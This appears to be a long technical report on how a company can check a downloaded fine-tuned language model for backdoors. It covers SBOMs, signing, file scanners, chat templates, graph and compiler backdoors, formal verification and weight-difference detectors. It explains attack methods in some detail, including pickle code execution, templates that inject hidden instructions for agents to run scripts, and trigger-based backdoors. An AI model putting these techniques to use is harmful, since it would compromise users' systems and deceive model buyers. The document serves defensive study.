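**Dataset hash.** If the publisher shares the dataset, the company can check that its copy is the one listed in the SBOM. That doesn't show that the publisher trained the model on it, and a malicious publisher could list a clean dataset instead. The hash could help in one case, where an honest publisher has downloaded a tampered copy of a well-known dataset. Its hash would differ from the original's, and a careful reader could notice. This requires a published hash for the original, and *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) points out that very large datasets are difficult to hash.

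**Security metrics** are scores on security tests, such as how well the model resists manipulation. The company can rerun the tests, but it would do so without the trigger. Souly and colleagues' backdoored model scored almost the same as the clean one on standard benchmarks, and there is no obvious reason why security benchmarks would be better at revealing a backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger.

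### Why matching against advisories fails

Like an ordinary SBOM, the vulnerability field relies on matching listed components to published faults. CISA points out that an advisory can also save work by showing that a suspected fault does no harm in practice.

An undiscovered backdoor has no advisory to match. The same is true of an undiscovered bug in a library, but code review and static analysis can find some bugs before an advisory exists. Popular libraries also have many users with a reason to examine them. A fine-tuned model from a little-known account may have a few hundred users, none of whom looks for backdoors, so there may never be an advisory. The company should expect a search to find nothing for either twin.

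### What the general baseline and the file formats cover

CISA's July 2026 baseline lets an SBOM leave out files that are not code, so a supplier could meet it without providing any information about the weights. The baseline also defines a component's hash as the hash of an "executable component artifact", and a file of numbers is not executable. The G7 list keeps that phrase but gives the weights as an example of what to hash. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may have components that the baseline's elements don't capture, and mentions model cards as a possible source of information about them.

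CISA also treats the accuracy and completeness of SBOM data as outside the document's scope. The baseline has a field for the author's signature, which lets a recipient confirm that the SBOM is the one its author wrote. For further checks, CISA suggests source-code repositories and tools that analyse compiled programs, since these can reveal unlisted components, such as a library the supplier left out. Such tools could not test a statement about training data, because the data isn't in the model file.

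The two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe models. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with a model card attached, with fields for the model's task, architecture, datasets, performance figures and limitations. SPDX has separate profiles for models and datasets, and links them through relationships such as "trained on". The choice of format makes little difference to a search for backdoors. Sharif notes in a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that both formats record a model's lineage without any cryptographic means of verifying it. With either format, the company can recompute a hash but has to trust any statement about how the model was trained.

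### How complete the records are

An SBOM field helps only if someone has filled it in. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate SBOMs for the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool generated each SBOM from the model's public repository and scored it out of 100 for completeness. The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69.

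| Information in the generated SBOM | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost all of the SBOMs had something in the description field, but only 211 had anything other than placeholder text. A check that counted filled fields would have rated the placeholders as complete descriptions.

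The study measures what one tool could extract from repositories, not what publishers put in SBOMs they wrote themselves, which might be better. Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. None of the 97,940 SBOMs recorded an intended use, but model cards often have a section on it, so the tool seems to have missed it. The figure for datasets is more believable. Among text-generation models with no linked research paper, which are probably the closest match to the company's candidate, about 35 per cent of SBOMs listed a dataset.

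Other evidence also suggests large gaps. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a multinational software company in which automated collection from sources such as Hugging Face filled 40 per cent of the fields for outside models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had better model cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded. A little-known fine-tune is therefore likely to have a thin record.

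Sometimes the information exists but the publisher won't release it. Friedman and Leiserson note that the vendors of many of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. Courtenay Ngo, of Microsoft, adds that the SBOM for a closed model may contain little more than the vendor's name, the version and a file hash. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to mark such gaps as unknown, which would at least stop a reader from taking missing information as a sign that nothing is wrong.

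They also argue that the G7 list can hardly serve as a baseline because it is explicitly "not mandatory", and that elements such as security controls are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. Fixing these problems would make SBOMs easier to compare, but a complete and well-standardised record of the backdoored model could still match its clean twin's in every field but the hash.

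### What a signature proves

The company can also check whether the publisher signed the model. The publisher signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Sigstore, a widely used signing system for open-source software, signs a short hash of the content instead of the whole file (*Sentry*, 2025). It can also replace long-lived keys with temporary ones tied to an online login and record their use in a public log (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026).

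The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has adapted this approach to models of any format and size. The signing tool lists every file in the model's folder and its hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, and then signs the manifest. The buyer's tool recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the identity the buyer expects. Verification fails if even one weight has changed since the signing.

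A valid signature on the candidate model would show that the holder of the publisher's key signed these exact files and that nobody has altered them since. The publisher of the backdoored twin could plant the backdoor before signing, and the signature would still be valid.

Some descriptions of model signing don't make this limit clear. Red Hat lists help against "model or dataset poisoning" among the benefits. Signing can stop somebody from changing a dataset after its owner has signed it, but it doesn't protect against poisoned examples that were already there. Ngo similarly describes a signed SBOM for AI as a verifiable attestation of the integrity of a model's inputs and processes. The signature protects the document from later changes but doesn't guarantee that its contents are accurate.

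Signing has been rare on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21 per cent. Even those were hard to verify independently, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) therefore had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid.

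Both studies predate the OpenSSF specification, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But a signature only protects people who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual.

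### PoisonGPT and the attacks a signature would stop

A demonstration from July 2023 shows where signatures help. Staff at Mithril Security, a French company, changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Their editing method, ROME, adds the product of a single column and a single row to one table of weights, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. The altered model, PoisonGPT, scored within about 0.1 percentage points of the original on a benchmark. Mithril Security staff uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

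The false answer had no secret trigger, since anyone who asked about the moon landing could see it. But as in the running example, the harm was in the weights and ordinary tests missed it.

If EleutherAI had signed its models and a user had checked for its signature, the copy under the misspelled name would have failed verification. So would weights that an intruder had swapped into EleutherAI's real repository, or a file that someone had altered during the download. These are realistic attacks, and signing is a good defence against them.

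A user who checked only that some valid signature existed would have less protection, because the EleuterAI account could have validly signed its own upload. The user has to know which identity to expect and notice the missing "h". A signature also would not have helped if EleutherAI itself had trained on poisoned data or deliberately planted the false fact.

The company's candidate model is a similar case. Its publisher isn't impersonating anybody, so a signature check would find no mismatch. The check can confirm that the model came from the little-known account, but the company still has to decide whether to trust that account.

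Mithril Security used PoisonGPT to promote a product for proving how a model was made. The demonstration is simple enough that this commercial interest hardly weakens it.

### When the signed file is not the one that runs

Many users run a quantised copy of a model instead of the file its developer signed. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. At four bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to about 4. A third party usually makes the copy, and quantisation changes nearly every byte, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to it. The third party can sign the copy, but that proves only who made it, not that they started from the signed model or added nothing.

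An independent party could check a quantised model by repeating the quantisation and comparing the result with the published file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and found that none published enough information to do this. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to produce the file, partly because GGUF has no field for them.

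However, for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly. Better records could therefore make this check practical. It would catch tampering by a third party during quantisation, but not a backdoor already in the original, because honest quantisation of a backdoored model gives the same file every time. If the company downloads a quantised version of its candidate, it also has to trust whoever quantised it.

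### Checking how the model was trained

The company could in principle check the publisher's account of the training by repeating it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment in the data. Fine-tuning 7 billion weights on 10 million fragments would then take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 18 minutes on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Pre-training the base model on 2 trillion fragments would take the same processor more than six years. Repeating the fine-tuning would be practical for the company if the publisher shared the data and settings, but repeating the pre-training probably would not.

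Even an honest repeat of the training run would rarely produce the same file. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order matters. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. A graphics processor splits each sum among many small units, and the order can change with the hardware, the software version and sometimes from one run to the next. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so these differences accumulate. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but then the person checking needs nearly the same hardware and software.

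The company could accept a retrained model that is close to the published one without matching it exactly, but an attacker could then hide changes within the permitted difference. Liu and Tsai measured this problem for quantisation, where untampered results differ much less than they would after training. Random changes to as many as 0.2 per cent of the weights, or 14 million in a model with 7 billion, could pass as normal variation between computers. Their statistical test also failed to detect a change aimed at the table that represents individual words.

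Once the company had repeated the fine-tuning, it would have its own version of the model and no need for the publisher's. That version would be free of anything the publisher had secretly added outside the stated recipe, but if the dataset contained poisoned examples, the company's own training would have added the backdoor.

Alternatively, a trusted system could record the training as it happens. For ordinary software, the SLSA framework defines signed statements, called attestations, that identify the system that built a program, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of all the inputs. An equivalent attestation for a model would tie the finished weights to a particular base model, training script and dataset.

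Several prototypes do this. *AIBoMGen* (2026) runs the training on its own platform and produces a signed SBOM with hashes of the data and the resulting model. The time needed to produce the SBOM barely changed with the length of the training run, but the tests used one consumer-grade machine, so they don't show how the system would perform on large models. Erfan and colleagues list three others, Atlas, Laminator and Mithril Security's AICert, which use special hardware to authenticate the record. A buyer then has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer instead of the publisher.

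Attested training would help the company, because a publisher who fine-tuned on poisoned data could no longer list the hash of a clean dataset. The twins' dataset hashes would then have to differ too, but the company still couldn't tell from the hashes which dataset was poisoned. Someone would have to obtain the data and search many thousands of examples for perhaps a hundred bad ones. This might be feasible if the trigger were a fixed phrase and the reviewer recognised the flawed code that kept appearing next to it. A trigger based on topic or style would be harder to spot. The poison could also be in the base model's training data, which most buyers will never see.

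The company can't get such a record afterwards, because the system has to observe the training while it runs and the candidate's publisher has already finished training it.

### What the defenders of SBOMs claim

Proponents of SBOMs for AI mostly don't claim that these documents detect backdoors. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" by itself to increase security along the supply chain, and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and advisories. Friedman and Leiserson argue for much wider use of these documents but warn that a component inventory cannot fully capture how a system behaves or reveal every security problem.

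Their main argument is that once somebody identifies a bad model or dataset, a company with a good inventory can quickly locate every system that uses it. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, also presents shorter response times as a benefit. Google (2025) hopes to extend signing to datasets and build tamper-proof records on top of the signatures, which it thinks could automate much of the response to a compromised model.

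This is a good reason to keep the SBOM, and for that purpose the lineage field may be more useful than the hash. An advisory that listed only the hash of a backdoored base model would match none of the models fine-tuned from it.

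## Scanning the model's files and code

The company can scan the downloaded files for malicious code before it loads them. Scanners for model files mostly examine pickle, an older format in which loading a model runs a small program. The candidate is a safetensors file, which contains no program, but it comes with other files that can contain logic.

### How loading a pickle file can run malware

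Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out one by one as it loads the file. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most of them do routine work, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. A few can import any Python function by name or call a function that the file has imported.

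An honest model needs these powerful instructions too. To rebuild one table of weights, a typical file makes Python do three things:

1. Import a PyTorch function that builds tables.
2. Collect the table's dimensions and the location of its numbers.
3. Call the function with those values.

A malicious file can follow the same steps with a different function. For example, it can import `os.system`, which passes text to the operating system as a command, and call it with the attacker's command. The computer then runs that command during loading, before anyone has prompted the model.

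Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, but pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 per cent of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The *DITTO* figure covers only new repositories, so the two figures don't directly measure a decline, but they suggest that most publishers of new models now choose other formats.

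### What a scanner does

A scanner decodes the instructions without running them. It finds the pickle data, which in a PyTorch file is inside a ZIP archive, then collects the name of every function the instructions would import and checks the names against a list. ModelScan, from the security firm Protect AI, flags any function on its list of dangerous functions. Fickling uses a list of permitted functions and flags everything else. PickleScan combines both kinds of list. Hugging Face runs PickleScan, ModelScan and a scanner from JFrog on every uploaded file, according to Ohayon and colleagues.

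Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues for using a list of permitted imports. A list of dangerous functions would have to cover nearly every Python library, which is impossible in practice, while most popular models import the same few functions. However, scanning with a list of permitted imports also flags harmless models that import something unusual.

A scanner that uses either kind of list checks which functions a file imports but not what the file does with them. Python's `getattr`, for example, retrieves part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many harmless models use it to rebuild their own components. Qin and colleagues examined 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in any of them. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models,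 that used `getattr` for ordinary purposes.

Their own scanner, DITTO, also tracks what happens to each imported function. In one malicious model, it recorded 258 steps and kept the two that mattered, where the file imported `eval` and called it on a string of code. A language model then classifies the remaining steps as normal loading or not. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the older tools. The results depend on the language model used. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in the researchers' test and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the clean ones. With the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92.

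A user can also load the file with a restricted loader, which imports only items on a permitted list. PyTorch's restricted loader has been on by default since late 2024. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 per cent of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled contained a model that this loader could not load. Some libraries therefore switch it off, and their users must rely on scanners again.

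### How many malicious files there are

Scanners have flagged far more files on Hugging Face than anyone has confirmed as malicious. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These are a vendor's counts of its own alerts. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are false alarms.

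The newest count of malicious files is much smaller. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. It seems to have looked only for malicious GGUF files, so it doesn't show how many malicious pickle files the site contained. It is one researcher's work, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

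These figures, like JFrog's earlier count of 400 models, cover malicious code or instructions that resemble it. They do not cover weight backdoors, so a low figure is not evidence that weight backdoors are rare.

The scanners' error rates are uncertain. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 959 clean and 92 malicious files, and Ohayon and colleagues tested the same three on 648 clean and 79 malicious files. The table shows the share of clean files that each scanner wrongly flagged and the share of malicious files that it missed.

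| Scanner | Wrongly flagged (Qin) | Missed (Qin) | Wrongly flagged (Ohayon) | Missed (Ohayon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 100% | 2.5% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 14.3% | 42.9% |

The choice of files explains part of the disagreement. When Ohayon and colleagues tested PickleScan on a different set of clean files, collected by Kellas and colleagues, it wrongly flagged only about 7 per cent. But ModelScan again flagged every clean file in that set, whereas Qin and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 4.9 per cent for ModelScan on largely the same files. The two teams must have run ModelScan differently or interpreted its output differently.

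The results for Fickling are also unclear. Its maker, Trail of Bits, reports that the tool caught every malicious file and passed 99 per cent of the safe ones. Qin and colleagues say that the default list they tested permits only a handful of built-in functions, so Trail of Bits was probably testing a longer list made for machine-learning files. Trail of Bits also made its malicious test files by inserting malware into clean ones, and these may be easier to catch than files made by an attacker. The percentages that Ohayon and colleagues published for their own test are consistent only if Fickling gave a verdict on at most 154 of the 727 files.

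Conventional antivirus software did badly on the same files: ClamAV caught 3 of the 79 malicious ones. Researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that model scanners failed to flag. If the company had to use a pickle file, running several scanners and loading the file on an isolated machine would be better than trusting any one of these error rates.

### What a safetensors file leaves to inspect

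The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header, and the header describes the tables. An entry for one table might be:

`"layers.0.mlp.up_proj.weight": {"dtype": "BF16", "shape": [11008, 4096], "data_offsets": [0, 90177536]}`

This table has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, or 45,088,768 numbers. At two bytes each, they fill the first 90,177,536 bytes after the header. A scanner can do the same calculation for every table and check that together they fill the rest of the file exactly. According to Düzgün, the standard loader rejects a file that fails this check, so an attacker can't append a program after the last table. GGUF has no such rule, and two of the five malicious models had a Windows program hidden at the end of the file. Kellas and colleagues consider safetensors secure, citing independent audits.

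About 14 gigabytes of numbers follow the header. In the 16-bit format named in the example, 1 is stored as the bytes `80 3F` and −2 as `00 C0`, so the four numbers of the earlier toy backdoor would be `80 3F 80 3F 80 3F 00 C0`. Almost any pair of bytes is an ordinary number. A scanner could report the few that stand for infinity or an undefined result, but a backdoor doesn't need them. The numbers contain no instructions for the scanner to decode and no function names to look up. The clean model and the backdoored model have the same header, and both pass the scan.

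Both models would also get the same scan result if the publisher had used pickle. PyTorch stores the numbers separately from the pickle instructions in the archive, and the instructions for rebuilding the tables would be identical for the two models. A scanner might raise a false alarm over one of the imports, but it would do so for both.

### The chat template

Some backdoors are outside the weights, in places that a person or a tool can read. For the company, the most important of these places is probably the chat template. A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, and the template is a small program that builds this text from the messages and marks who wrote each one. The template for a safetensors model is usually in a separate text file next to the weights.

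Templates are written in Jinja, which has `if` statements, so a template can check the user's message for a phrase and add a hidden instruction when the phrase appears. If the instruction told the candidate to write insecure code, the company would see the same behaviour as with the backdoored twin, even though the candidate's weights were clean.

Attackers have already used this method. In three of the five models that Düzgün found, a trigger phrase made the template add a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. In the other two, the template added an instruction to start every answer with a command that would launch the program hidden in the file. The publisher uploaded these two with harmless templates and changed them later, so a buyer who checked on the first day would have found nothing wrong with the templates. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the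 Hong Kong news site HK01, that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads.

Unlike the weights, a template is short enough for a person to read in full. Harmless templates also contain `if` statements, but these normally depend on who wrote a message or whether the model can use tools. A condition on the wording of the user's message would be a strong warning sign. The company could also compare the template with the base model's and ask the publisher to explain any difference.

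Pillar Security (2025), which sells AI security products, recommends inspecting templates for unexpected conditions. It also warns that an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a malicious one. A company using the model should therefore read the template in its downloaded copy. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, told Pillar Security that they did not consider this a fault in their platforms, which leaves the checking to users.

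### Custom model code

A model with a new design may need Python files that define its operations. The loading library runs those files if the user allows it, so the publisher can run code on the user's machine even when the weights are in safetensors. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog discovered in November 2026. An account published what it called a fine-tuned Llama model, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program ran before the library read any weights. About five hours later, the account changed its name and published a second model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning about the second model.

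The malicious code can also sit in a script that the user runs by hand. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page with instructions for visitors to run such a script. The page recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number.

Static analysis works well here because these files are ordinary programs. It can find calls to `eval`, connections to unknown servers and text encoded to hide its meaning. The company can also avoid most of the risk by not running the publisher's code, since its candidate has the same design as a well-known base model and a standard library can run it. If loading the candidate still required permission to run custom code, the company would have a reason to reject it.

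However, the standard library needs to be up to date. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, found libraries that ran text from a model's metadata as code. It notified the affected vendors of these flaws in April 2025, and by that December it had found no attacker using them.

### The computational graph

Safetensors stores only tables, but some other formats, such as ONNX, which is used to move models between systems, also store the computational graph. The graph lists the model's operations and shows how numbers pass between them. An attacker can add operations to it that check for a trigger and replace the output. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes the usual form of this backdoor as a second path from input to output that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

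Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, built an example for the security vendor HiddenLayer. They took a small network that detects people in camera images and added operations that detect a red square in the top left corner. The altered network classified every test image with the square as containing no people, and its accuracy on other images stayed at 76.77 per cent.

They then trained the network further on clean images, as a buyer might. The backdoor in the graph still worked every time, because this training changes the weights but not the added operations. For comparison, they had also planted a backdoor in the weights by fine-tuning. The further training cut that backdoor's success rate from 74 to 36 per cent, the same as in the original network with no backdoor, so it had apparently removed the backdoor completely.

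The graph backdoor is tougher than the one in the weights but easier to find. A diagram of the clean network shows a single path from input to output. In the altered network, extra branches leave the input, check the three colour channels and rejoin at an operation that chooses between two outputs. Palo Alto Networks recommends Netron, a free viewer, for finding such additions. A large language model's graph has thousands of operations, so a person could miss an added one in a diagram, but a program could compare the graph with that of the published design. According to Protect AI, ModelScan covers some related cases in other formats, such as custom operators in TensorFlow models.

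The candidate model's safetensors file has no computational graph to alter. The company's own software supplies the operations, so a backdoor in them would be a fault in that software, not the downloaded file.

### The compiler

Before a model runs on a phone or a particular chip, a compiler often translates it into machine code. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this step. The weights, training data and original graph remain clean, so no inspection of the model file can find the backdoor. In the paper's tests, the backdoor worked every time and did not change the output on clean inputs.

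The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between successive uses of "and". When the trigger is present, a text classifier that normally flags harmful content reports that there is none. The researchers found no instance of their text trigger in the whole of Wikipedia, so ordinary test data would be very unlikely to contain it. They estimate its unpredictability at 22 bits, or about 4 million possibilities. A defender who knew the style of trigger could perhaps try them all on a small classifier. Their image trigger has 300 bits, which makes such a search infeasible.

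Clifford and colleagues conclude that a defender can reliably detect this backdoor only at the stage where the attacker inserts it. The defender has to examine the compiler's source code or check that the machine code performs the same computation as the original model, which is difficult. The publisher can't insert the backdoor this way if the company compiles the candidate itself with a compiler it trusts, but a company that downloads a compiled model has to trust whoever compiled it.

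### Why code analysis does not carry over to weights

Custom code, templates and graphs contain conditions and calls that an inspector can recognise. The techniques used to inspect them fail on the weights, each for a different reason.

A search for suspicious calls finds nothing, because a dense model performs the same additions, multiplications and few fixed functions whatever its weights are. Tracking untrusted data is useful in ordinary code because user input should reach only some parts of a program. In a language model, nearly every number the model computes depends on all the earlier words in the prompt, so the analyser would conclude that untrusted text can influence the whole output. This is true of both twins, because language models are supposed to work this way.

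Antivirus programs look for sequences of bytes known from earlier malware, but a backdoor has no fixed sequence. An attacker who reorders the units in a layer, and rearranges the connected weights to match, gets a different file that computes the same function. A layer with 11,008 units has 11,008 × 11,007 × … × 1 possible orders, a number with almost 40,000 digits. The attacker can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3, which doesn't change the result for a unit like the one in the toy example. Even without these changes, training the same backdoor into two different base models would produce different weights. Statistical tests on weights don't need an exact match, but they look for unusual values and can't identify the rule a backdoor follows.

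A scanner also has no specification of correct output to check the model against. A login program should admit only people with the right password, so a line that admits everyone called `zx81` is plainly wrong. But nobody has written down what a coding assistant should produce for every prompt, and insecure code is the right answer if a teacher asks for an example of a common flaw. Both twins have also learned thousands of legitimate conditions, such as writing comments in French when the request is in French. A tool that could list every condition in the weights would still need a way to tell which ones were backdoors.

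### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification, the most ambitious kind of static analysis, aims to prove that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, including inputs nobody has tested. Researchers have also developed it for neural networks, where a suitable proof would rule out a backdoor without anyone having to find the trigger.

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU units, like the unit in the toy example. Each unit is either off, when its total is negative and it outputs zero, or on, when it passes its total along unchanged. Once a verifier assumes a pattern of on and off units, the calculation is linear, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input that produces that pattern breaks the property. But each unit doubles the number of possible patterns, so a network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300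 units.

Verifiers calculate the range of values each unit can receive and skip the patterns that can't occur. In the toy example, if the third word is absent, the total never exceeds zero, so the verifier can ignore the case where the unit is on. This saves a lot of work on some networks but very little on others.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete when the property consists of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. A computer can quickly check whether a given input breaks the property, but no known method can find such an input, or prove that none exists, in a reasonable time for every network. Most computer scientists believe that no such method is possible. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't mean that every network is hard to verify, and it is separate from the cryptographic limits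 on detecting backdoors.

Katz and colleagues verified networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLU units. One property was that a certain output stays below a fixed threshold if another aircraft is far away and much slower. Later tools can handle much larger networks if the property is narrow enough. The 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, included an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the properties concerned small changes to a given picture, in some cases to a single pixel.

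That classifier has about a fiftieth as many weights as the company's candidate. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has about 350,000 units in its feed-forward components and uses all of them for each word fragment in the prompt. Most such models also use smoother functions than ReLU, and their attention components multiply computed numbers together, so fixing which units are on no longer makes the calculation linear. Verifiers can estimate ranges for these operations, but the estimates grow looser with each layer. Current tools are far from being able to prove a useful property of such a model for all prompts.

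A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. The company might want to prove that adding a phrase to a harmless request never makes the candidate write insecure code. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 word fragments, the proof would have to cover about 10⁴⁵ ten-fragment phrases for each request. The company would also need a formal definition of insecure code and an exception for phrases that legitimately ask for it, such as "leave the flaw in so that students can find it", but nobody has formally defined which phrases those are.

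## Comparing the weights with those of the base model

Each of the candidate's weights can be compared with its counterpart in the base model, even though nobody can specify what the candidate should produce for every prompt. The company can subtract one file from the other and examine only what the fine-tuning changed.

Several researchers have built weights-only detectors, which apply statistical tests to a model's weights without running the model. In some published experiments, these detectors separated backdoored fine-tunes from clean ones without error. They are the main exception to the idea that a buyer has to run a model to find a backdoor. SBOM tools and ordinary static analysers don't perform such tests, so TrendAI's claim about those two checks still holds.

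### The weight difference

For each table of weights, the weight difference is

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base)

If the publisher used LoRA, Δ*W* is the product *BA* of the adapter's two thin tables, and an adapter published on its own provides it directly. The number of columns in *B*, which is also the number of rows in *A*, is called the rank. A typical layer in a 7-billion-parameter model has four attention tables and three feed-forward tables. With a rank of 16, the adapter for one such layer has these sizes:

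| Tables in one layer | Numbers in the base model | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Four attention tables | 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 67,108,864 | 4 × 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 |
| Three feed-forward tables | 3 × 11,008 × 4,096 = 135,266,304 | 3 × 16 × (11,008 + 4,096) = 724,992 |
| Whole layer | 202,375,168 | 1,249,280 |

The adapter has about 0.6 per cent as many numbers as the layer. Over 32 layers that is still 40 million, too many to read, but they are easier to summarise because *BA* is a sum of only 16 pieces, each a column multiplied by a row. The row matches a pattern in the layer's input, and the piece adds the column to the output when that pattern is present.

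A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, rewrites any table as a sum of this kind and puts the strongest piece first:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is an input pattern, each *u* an output direction, and each σ, called a singular value, is the strength of its piece. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per table, while full fine-tuning can produce up to 4,096 because it can change every weight freely.

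### What a detector measures in an adapter

A backdoor is a narrow rule with one condition and one kind of response, so it might show up as one or two unusually strong pieces. A broad lesson, such as writing better Python, would presumably spread over many. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, turn this guess into five measurements of Δ*W*. A made-up case with four singular values shows how four of them behave:

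| Measurement | Evenly spread update | Concentrated update |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 1, 1, 1 |
| Largest singular value | 2 | 5 |
| Overall size (root of the sum of squares) | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Concentration (largest divided by the sum) | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Entropy (highest when all are equal) | 1.39 | 1.07 |

The fifth measurement, kurtosis, rises when a table has a few extreme entries among many ordinary ones.

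The detector takes these five measurements from each of the four attention tables in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. To fit the coefficients, the researchers need adapters that they already know to be clean or backdoored. They use a separate set of adapters to choose the threshold, which they place a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored score. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.35. If the two groups overlap, they choose the threshold that gives the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate.

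Combining the measurements matters because overall size was almost useless by itself, and kurtosis nearly separated the two groups in Llama but was much weaker in the other two model families.

### Perfect scores on small models

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each family, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to set up the detector and another 50 of each to test it. No detector made an error in these tests. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, an earlier version that covered only Llama, reported 97 per cent accuracy with under 2 per cent false positives.

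The test was easier than the company's problem. The test backdoors used the same shares of poisoned data as the calibration backdoors and the same two triggers, the phrase "Important update:" and the rare token "cf". The clean test adapters came from four datasets that the detector had already seen, none of them about coding. The adapters apparently changed only one layer, whereas published adapters usually change many. Even with no false alarms among the 50 clean test adapters per family, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

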